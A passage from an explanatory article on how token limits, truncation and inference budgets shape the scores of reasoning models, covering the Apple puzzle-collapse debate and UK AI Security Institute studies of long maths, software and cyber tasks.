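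The advantage is most useful when software can check the results. On formal proofs, which a program can verify, parallel attempts without thinking were as accurate as ordinary thinking, while using a quarter of the tokens and taking a seventh of the time. On AIME 2025, with 3,500 tokens per attempt, at least one attempt was correct on 53.7% of problems without thinking and on 40.0% with it. When the researchers chose one answer by majority vote, the scores were 33.3% without thinking and 30.0% with it, a difference of one problem.

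Even without its thinking block, the model did far better on AIME and LiveCodeBench than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. So its training improved its solutions as well as teaching it to think at length first. But since the model learned by imitation, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would do the same.

### What small models can tell us about frontier systems

The main experiments on both sides used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They show that a big rise in pass@1 isn't enough to prove a new ability, because the base model may already solve the same problems occasionally. They also show that reinforcement learning can sometimes create new abilities, at least in controlled tasks.

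These results can't show that frontier models have the same limits. The training run in the first table lasted 450 steps on 2,000 problems, whereas DeepSeek trained the much larger R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Frontier models also learn from long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues didn't include this kind of training in their experiments, and they suggest it as a way to produce new abilities.

Long tasks also make the test harder to run. A base model might complete each part of a job now and then but almost never the whole job, so even thousands of attempts could all fail. A tester would need to score the parts separately to find out whether training had added an ability or made existing ones reliable enough to use together. For closed models, only the developers can do this, because outsiders don't have the versions from before reinforcement learning.

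## What happens when the tokens run out before the answer?

Most tests mark a response wrong if the output cap cuts it off, even if the model was a few lines from a correct answer. A low score can mean that the problems were too hard or that the cap was too low. Testers can tell the two apart if they record which responses finished and how accurate the finished ones were.

### Splitting a score into finished and unfinished responses

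Suppose a model takes a test of 100 problems under a token cap. It finishes its response to 40 of them and gets 38 right. The software cuts off the other 60 responses, and the grading program finds a correct answer in three of those. The score is 41%, although the model was right on 95% of the problems it finished.

For a cap of $b$ tokens, the general formula is

$$\text{accuracy}(b)=F(b)\,a_{\text{finished}}+\bigl(1-F(b)\bigr)\,a_{\text{truncated}}$$

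where $F(b)$ is the share of responses that finish within the cap, and the two $a$ terms are the accuracy of finished and truncated responses. A higher cap raises the score mainly by raising $F(b)$.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, used this formula to study Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. They gave it the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and applied the same cap to both modes:

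| Output cap | Score, thinking off | Score, thinking on | Thinking responses that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 50.8% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 256 tokens | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| 512 tokens | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |

Performance with thinking matched performance without it only when the cap reached about 2,048 tokens. At that cap, thinking used an average of 744 tokens per problem, compared with 153 without it.

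At 512 tokens, the finished responses were 99.0% accurate and the truncated ones 31.8%. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, which has to match the score in the table because all the numbers come from the same responses. Predicting other results from a small sample is a better test. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 50 problems each and used them to predict the model's accuracy at different caps, with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

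The model got 99.0% of the problems it finished within 512 tokens right, so thinking didn't make it worse at arithmetic. But that figure overstates how well it would do on the whole test with no cap, because the problems it can finish in 512 tokens are mostly the easier ones.

Truncated responses can score above zero because the grading program takes the last number in the text when it finds no clearly marked final answer. Without this fallback, the thinking score at 512 tokens drops from 57% to below 6%. Nie and colleagues take this as confirmation that truncated reasoning rarely contains a readable answer. However, responses without thinking scored 87.5% at 256 tokens, even though fewer than 1% of them had a marked answer. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from requiring a marked answer. If the program recognized every finished answer and gave truncated responses zero, the thinking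 score at 512 tokens would be 37%.

The formula also shows how many responses must finish before thinking pays off. If the two accuracies stayed the same, thinking would match the 93.1% score without thinking when

$$F=\frac{93.1-31.8}{99.0-31.8}\approx 0.91$$

The actual share was 37.4%. On harder problems, thinking needs a higher token cap before it improves scores. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% on MATH-500 without thinking and 54.8% with it. With a cap of 4,096, it scored 68.6% without thinking and 71.0% with it.

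### When a newer model looks worse

Nie and colleagues ran larger models too, and at 512 tokens these did far worse with thinking on:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% |

They conclude that larger models lose more to truncation because their reasoning is longer. But the big drop is between the first two models, which are almost the same size and come from different generations. In a smaller check on 120 problems, Qwen3-32B with thinking scored 60.0% at the same cap, about the same as Qwen3-8B. The newer generation's longer reasoning therefore seems a more likely cause than size. A tester who compared the 8B and 9B models at this cap, with thinking on, would conclude that the newer one was much worse at grade-school maths.

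When truncation lowers a model's score, shortening its reasoning can also make it seem to reason better. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, changed how quickly part of Qwen3.5-2B's internal memory fades, which shortened its reasoning. Its score on a set of maths problems rose from 66.5% to 76.0%, mainly because more responses finished within the budget.

Unfinished reasoning can still be useful. Nie and colleagues took 106 MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-8B hadn't finished with thinking turned off, and let it think for 1,024 tokens, which wasn't enough to finish any of them. The truncated responses scored 10.4%. When the researchers passed the same unfinished reasoning to a second call, with up to 256 tokens reserved for the answer, the score rose to 35.8%. Some of that gain may come from extra work in those 256 tokens.

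Some models do worse with unfinished reasoning than with none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 at half its usual token budget scored 53% without reasoning and 17% when the limit cut its reasoning short. The damage varies greatly between models. A Grok model kept 80–90% accuracy at 30% of the budget.

### Three ways to test under a limit

Researchers who want to know how a score depends on tokens can apply a limit in three ways:

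| Method | What the tester does | What the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting afterwards | Lets the model finish, keeps the first part of its reasoning and asks for an answer | It has to answer now |
| Rerunning under a cap | Sets a lower output cap and grades whatever comes out | Nothing about the limit |
| Announcing the limit | States a number of tokens in the prompt | The number, which it may not follow |

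Suppose a model reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens of reasoning, checks it for another 3,000 and then writes it down. Cutting the finished reasoning to 4,000 tokens would probably still give a correct answer. Rerunning the model with a 4,000-token cap would stop it while it was still checking, and the test would mark it wrong because it hadn't written an answer. If the prompt included the limit, the model might check less and finish in time, or it might run over.

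Cutting the reasoning after a run has finished saves compute, because one run can supply results for every limit. But the score also depends on how the tester extracts an answer from the unfinished reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared four ways of doing this at limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The method that used an answering model called Jev had the highest average accuracy at every limit. It did better than forcing an answer in 21 of 35 pairings of a reasoning model with a test, and worse in none.

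Some researchers keep a percentage of each finished chain of thought instead of a fixed number of tokens, as Yang and colleagues did to measure Qwen3 models at different budgets. Keeping half leaves 1,000 tokens of a 2,000-token chain but 10,000 of a 20,000-token one. This method helps show how far into its reasoning a model finds the answer, but not what the model would score under a real limit, because nobody knows a chain's full length in advance.

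When a prompt states a token limit, the test measures both how well the model solves problems and how well it follows the instruction. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) reports that models don't reliably stay within a token budget even when the prompt states one. Carlon and colleagues found something similar in the experiments described earlier.

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* tested budget forcing, which ends a model's reasoning at a set point and makes it answer. The stopping points ranged from 0 to 28,000 tokens, and the rest of a 32,000-token cap was left for the answer. This also kept models that had started repeating themselves from using up the whole cap. The best stopping point depended on the model and the task. One model, OpenReason-7B, did best on average with no reasoning.

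### How the cap changes the ranking

Rerunning under a cap comes closest to what a user with that cap would get. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, did this with four open models at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Two were the reasoning models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, and two were ordinary Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The leader changed with the cap on all three tests:

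| Output cap | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama 70B, 62.4% | Llama 70B, 21.3% | Llama 8B, 7.1% |
| 512 | gpt-oss-20b, 79.2% | Llama 70B, 49.4% | Llama 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | gpt-oss-20b, 92.3% | Llama 70B, 63.3% | Llama 70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% | gpt-oss-20b, 70.8% | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0% |

On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b trailed the larger Llama model by 15 points at 1,024 tokens and led it by about 4 at 4,096, although chance could explain that lead. Some of these scores mean little. On GPQA Diamond, the small Llama model led at 512 tokens with 21.2%, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

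Even the highest cap, 4,096 tokens, cut off 59.7% of Qwen3-32B's GPQA Diamond responses but only 0.5% of the larger Llama model's. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore also compared the models on only the questions that all four had finished. Qwen3-32B came first on MATH-500 in this comparison, with 86.7%, so gpt-oss-20b had led on the full test because it finished more often. The full score is more useful to someone limited to 4,096 tokens, while the second comparison is closer to a test of reasoning. But questions that every model finishes tend to be easy, and GPQA Diamond had only 71 of them.

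Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that 3–19% of questions had a finished, correct answer at one cap and a finished, wrong one at a higher cap. They call this overthinking, but small numerical differences between runs could explain it more simply. They had turned off random sampling, and the model doesn't know the cap, so a response that finishes in 500 tokens should otherwise be the same whether the cap is 1,000 or 4,000. Nie and colleagues found that such differences moved scores by about five points when they repeated runs on different hardware.

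A low cap can also make a much stronger model look weak. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, list these results on the 30 problems of AIME 2025:

| Model | Average tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 1,714 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,020 | 10.0% |
| Kimi, 1 trillion parameters | 2,048 | 0% |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters, trained to be brief | 1,945 | 30.0% |

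Kimi's responses averaged exactly 2,048 tokens, which suggests that every one hit a cap of that size. Gemini's average was so close to 2,048 that most of its responses probably did too. The small Qwen model used about as many tokens on average, but its cap was 8,192, so it could use more on the hardest problems. Two models with similar averages may therefore have had different caps.

### The collapse in Apple's puzzles

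The best-known argument about token limits began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi** starts with a stack of $n$ disks on one of three pegs. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves.
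- **Checker Jumping** has $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space between them. The two colours swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
- **River Crossing** has $n$ actors and their $n$ agents, who cross a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
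- **Blocks World** asks for stacks of lettered blocks to be rearranged by moving only the top block of a stack.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. A single illegal move made the whole attempt wrong. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and 25 attempts at each size.

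On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both scored close to zero, which the researchers called a collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight disks, which takes 255.

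Two other findings seemed to point to a deeper problem than a lack of tokens. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, even though most of their budget was left. They also did no better when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

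### Was the token limit to blame?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the collapse came largely from the design of the tests. At about 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution has the following length:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
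| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could list the full Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 or more disks, even if it could work out every move. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures.

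Both objections are correct, and both show that some of the largest puzzles were invalid tests. But they don't explain the collapse at around eight disks, where the solution uses only 4% of the token limit. The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain it because he assumed that the model writes out the whole list again after every move. The token count would then grow with the square of the number of moves, which puts the limit at six or seven disks. After readers noted that the models don't work this way, Lawsen corrected the estimate and acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit.

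According to the corrected comment, models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model solving the Tower of Hanoi wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that accepts only complete lists of moves would mark this answer wrong, even if every move listed was right.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion, citing where the first wrong move occurred. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. A model that runs out of tokens or stops early leaves a list that is correct up to where it ends, but these lists contained illegal moves long before that point. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which can be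 solved in 11 moves.

This is good evidence that truncation didn't cause the collapse. But the collapse may not show a fundamental barrier, because small, random mistakes compound over many steps, as in the 500-step example earlier. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, it solves 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of ten-disk puzzles. A model that uses the right method but occasionally makes a mistake it doesn't correct would therefore also seem to collapse.

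Random slips at a constant rate don't explain the results, though. With eight disks, a first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about one in 40 moves. At that rate, Claude would have solved only about 46% of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles grew.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, so they could evidently state the method, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm numbers. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. A model can write down a rule correctly and still make mistakes when applying it hundreds of times.

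### Follow-up experiments and newer models

If a model lists only a few moves at a time, the output limit no longer matters. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on the Tower of Hanoi, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

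When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing using only cases that have a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro could get 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, probably because so few sequences of crossings work. The size of a puzzle can therefore be a poor guide to its difficulty. The critics were right about the invalid River Crossing cases, but the Tower of Hanoi results support Apple's side. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that tokens weren't the main constraint on the Tower of Hanoi, in tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with up to eight disks and 30,000 tokens.

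Newer models can carry out much longer sequences. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could execute in a single response. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task differed from Apple's puzzles, but the large gaps between models released in the same year suggest that the limit isn't common to all reasoning models.

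Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, studied where models make mistakes. They gave models the solution strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and had them make each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got each move wrong in at most 8% of attempts. Asking for the same move several times and taking a majority vote can fix most such mistakes.

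Checker Jumping was harder. Both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most moves right almost every time, but in the larger puzzles they got a few specific moves wrong more than half the time. Voting can't fix these errors, because most of the votes are for the wrong move. Whenever the votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's method, also called LEAD, has the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The software then takes a vote on the results. Planning ahead can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction.

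| Model and puzzle size | Moves | Solved with voting alone | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 13 checkers per side | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 checkers per side | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 checkers per side | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Both models ran at low effort. The hard moves differed from model to model, so they reflect each model's weaknesses more than the puzzle itself. A few hard moves could also explain why, in Apple's paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

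Sharp falls in accuracy still occur. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, among them Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They argue that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall is a sign of rough rules of thumb. But mistakes compound in their own formula, so it predicts a steep fall even for a model that has the right algorithm and rarely makes a mistake.

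The newest model in these puzzle studies, GPT-5.2, is older than GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. The puzzle sizes at which the 2025 models failed are therefore a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

### How to spot truncation in evaluation logs

Most truncated responses are easy to find if the tester kept the full text, the token counts and the code showing why each response ended. Some interfaces use the code "length" for a response that reached the cap and "stop" for one that ended normally.

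| What the log shows | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| A stop code for the output cap or a full context window | The software cut the response off |
| Many responses with exactly the same length as the cap | The same, even if the codes are missing |
| Thousands of reasoning tokens and an empty answer | The cap was reached during the reasoning |
| The same passage repeated up to the end | The model was in a loop, so a higher cap may not help |
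| A normal stop code and an incomplete list of steps | The model shortened its answer |
| A wrong step long before the cap | The model made a real mistake |

A stop code alone doesn't show whether the token limit affected the answer. The model that stopped listing Tower of Hanoi moves to save space would have had a normal code, and so would a model that the software had forced to answer early, unless the log also recorded the forced stop. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately, which makes it easy to see whether the reasoning left room for the answer.

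Testers should report the share of truncated responses for each model and each test, because an average can hide a high rate in one of them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) capped responses from eight models at 32,768 tokens. Fewer than 1% of responses reached the cap on MATH-500, but the four reasoning models reached it in 7–11% of their responses on AIME.

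That share also bounds what the model would score without a cap. If the test counts truncated responses as wrong and the model doesn't know the cap, its uncapped score would lie between the reported score and the reported score plus the truncated share. A model that scores 75% on AIME with 11% of its responses truncated could therefore score up to 86% without the cap. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond at 4,096 tokens, the range is about 60 points wide, so the reported score is a poor measure of how well the model reasons.

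The most direct way to check whether a token cap is lowering a score is to raise the cap and run the test again. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none wrong, so the 256-token cap had clearly been too low. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on 1,319 questions corrected no answers, made one wrong, and lengthened the average response by only 2.9 tokens. If the score and the average length both barely change when the cap rises, as they did there, truncation is no longer limiting the score.

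## How much do larger budgets reveal on long tasks?

Agents given at least 10 times the usual number of tokens solve noticeably more problems in research-level maths and cybersecurity, but hardly any more in medicine. Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. METR and Epoch AI have tested long software tasks, with mixed results.

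### How AISI set up its main study

In June 2026, AISI researchers published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which tracks scores over a wide range of total budgets. The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Earlier AISI results on cyber tasks brought the total to 12 models, the newest of which was Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

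| Test | Tasks | Total budget per run |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without multiple-choice questions | 100 | 5 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench, hard questions only | 100 | 10 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million |
| Capture-the-flag cyber tasks | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network | 1, with 32 steps | 100 million |

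In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In The Last Ones, the agent has to chain many such steps together to steal data from a protected database.

The budgets include input, reasoning and output tokens. Much of a budget can go to resending the same conversation with each call, as the earlier example of the 100,000-token agent showed. All six models in the main experiment ran at high or xhigh effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

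A large budget doesn't help if something else ends the run first, so the researchers worked around two common limits. To avoid running out of context window, they had the model write a summary that replaced the earlier turns whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, a technique called context compaction. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per run instead of only one, and after each answer they prompted the model to refine it or try a different approach.

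Each model made five runs per task with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five without. Runs with feedback ended at the first correct answer. In the others, the software replied only "Your answer has been saved" after each answer. To prevent endless loops, a separate model ended a run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. The cyber results all come from runs with feedback.

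The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first produced a correct answer. A run that succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 2 million and a success at 5 million. METR (2026) points out that this method gives the same results as separate runs at each budget only if the agent doesn't plan around the budget it expects. An agent that knew it had only a million tokens might choose a quicker method, so the curves could be slightly too low at small budgets.

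### Gains beyond the usual limits

The researchers compared scores at their own limits with scores at the limits that published evaluations typically use:

| Test | Typical published limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
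| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, which isn't from the paper, divides each gain by the size of the increase on a logarithmic scale, because some limits rose far more than others. Terminal-Bench gained little because its limit rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. SWE-Bench Pro gained almost nothing even though its limit nearly doubled.

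HealthBench is the clearest example of a test where more tokens don't raise scores. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, though the budget was more than 600 times as large. The researchers can't tell whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the grading was too noisy to detect improvements, or their set-up was a poor fit for the test.

The FrontierMath gain is much less certain than it looks. With only 12 tasks, each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half tasks per model. The gain also varied widely between models. The two oldest, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as budgets grew, while the later ones mostly kept improving. The problems were public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

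The typical token limits are partly estimates, because evaluators usually limit time on Terminal-Bench and the number of turns on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers used their own runs to estimate how many tokens a model would use before reaching those limits. The estimates ranged from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and from 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and the table uses the top of each range. Many evaluators publish no limits at all, and 42 of the 61 sources the researchers checked gave no token limit.

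### Why AISI also reports a 25% gain in software

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that larger budgets raised performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The June paper found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two tests because it started from larger budgets. AISI's figure covers an increase from 1 million tokens to 10 million, whereas the June paper starts from 7.3 million and 16 million. Nearly all of the improvement between 1 million and 10 million tokens comes before those starting points, so the June figures leave it out.

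The 25% also seems to be a relative increase. The July post gives a gain of about 22% for maths and academic questions, but neither FrontierMath nor Humanity's Last Exam scores rose by more than 12 points in the paper. The average FrontierMath score rose from about 51% at 1 million tokens to 62.5% at 10 million, an increase of 11.7 points, or 23% of the starting score. If the software figure was calculated the same way, it amounts to about 13 points.

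A tester who runs Terminal-Bench with a budget of 1 million tokens will miss a significant part of what a model can do, but will miss much less with a budget of 7 million.

### Solving harder tasks, or the same tasks more often

A newer model can outscore an older one by solving tasks the older one can't, by succeeding more often on tasks both can solve, or by using fewer tokens. The AISI researchers call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, to rule out a single lucky success. Reliability is the model's success rate on tasks within its reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs.

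Suppose an older model can solve four of ten tasks, each in 60% of its runs, and a newer one can solve seven, each in 80% of its runs. The average score rises from 24% to 56%. Better reach alone (seven tasks at 60%) would have raised it to 42%, and better reliability alone (four tasks at 80%) to 32%. Better efficiency doesn't change the score when the budget is large, but with a small budget it affects how many runs finish before the tokens run out.

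The researchers estimated how each quantity changed between the oldest and newest models on each test, for tasks of average difficulty. They left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Converted into percentages, the estimates are:

| Test | Tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
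| Capture the flag | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Reach grew on every test. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, it grew most among the harder tasks. Reliability improved on every test except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four of the six. The newer models in this study therefore scored higher mainly because they could do more, and only partly because they used tokens more efficiently.

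The token comparison is harder to interpret than the other two. A newer model also solves harder tasks, which take more tokens, so its average can stay the same even if it needs fewer tokens for every task the older model could solve. The researchers therefore also looked at only the tasks that every model could solve. The savings remained on all four tests, though on the cyber tasks they shrank from 75% to about 60%. FrontierMath had only four tasks that every model could solve, too few to analyse.

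Progress was also less even than these averages suggest. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

On every test, newer models tended to start solving tasks at lower budgets than older ones, which helps them in small-budget evaluations. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the cyber tasks, they also gained more from additional tokens, so their lead widened as the budget grew, and an evaluation that stopped early would have recorded only part of it. On the other three tests, newer models didn't clearly gain more from additional tokens than older ones.

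### Several answers, with and without feedback

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five tests in the main experiment. These are the gains from a run's first answer to the best result it reached:

| Test | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
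| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, models kept finding new correct answers for 12 or 13 submissions. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try the next most likely one. Few people with a real question could give that feedback, because they would need to know the answer already. Feedback is more realistic in programming or formal proofs, where software can check the work.

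HealthBench scores rose with repeated answers but barely rose with larger token budgets, probably because the replies are short. Several replies could fit into the usual 16,000 tokens, and models got nearly all of the gain from repeated answers within three submissions.

The study counts a run as correct if the model gave a correct answer at any point, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good reply and then made it worse, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct solution once they found it. The scores are therefore closer to pass@k than to what a user would get from a single reply. The researchers report that the scoring rule didn't change their conclusions about larger budgets.

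Few runs used up their token budget. Without feedback, more than 90% of the runs on every test except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On Terminal-Bench, about a third ran out of budget. So where a curve levels off in this study, the models had often stopped producing new answers, and different software or prompts might have kept them working on the problem. The researchers used one simple agent design for every test and regard their results as a lower bound.

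### One long run or ten short ones

The researchers also asked how best to divide a fixed number of tokens. They compared one run that had the whole budget with ten runs that had a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
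| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The scores are for the largest budget on each test. HealthBench replies aren't simply right or wrong, so for this comparison a reply counted as a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median.

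Splitting the budget across several runs helped most on the two tests where the model only answers a question. On the other three, the agent has to run programs, read the results and build on them, and a run that stops too early produces no usable result. On FrontierMath, ten runs beat a single run with the same total budget only once each of the ten had about a million tokens.

Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluation that gives every model many short attempts will therefore tend to favour older models.

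More answers also give a grader more chances to accept a wrong one. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, had graded the exam and HealthBench, so the researchers checked a sample of its decisions with two stronger models. On the exam, it accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain the gains. It rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so the exam scores are probably slightly too low. On HealthBench it made many more errors, but it was too lenient about as often as it was too strict.

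### Cyber tasks that take more than 10 million tokens

AISI's interest in large budgets began with cyber tasks, where evaluators had assumed that agents soon stop making progress. That was mostly true of older models, which lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failed approach, so longer runs raised the cost without improving the results.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private tasks with much larger limits than usual, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. All the models tested, which were released before and during November 2025, did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of tokens raised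 the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, the straight-line pattern explained earlier.

These runs cost less than their length suggests. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. A full evaluation is still expensive because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

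Irregular suggests choosing a limit by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts at a hard task produce these results:

| Limit | Average cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 | 1 | $100 |
| Medium | $4 | 20 | $20 |
| High | $12 | 24 | $50 |

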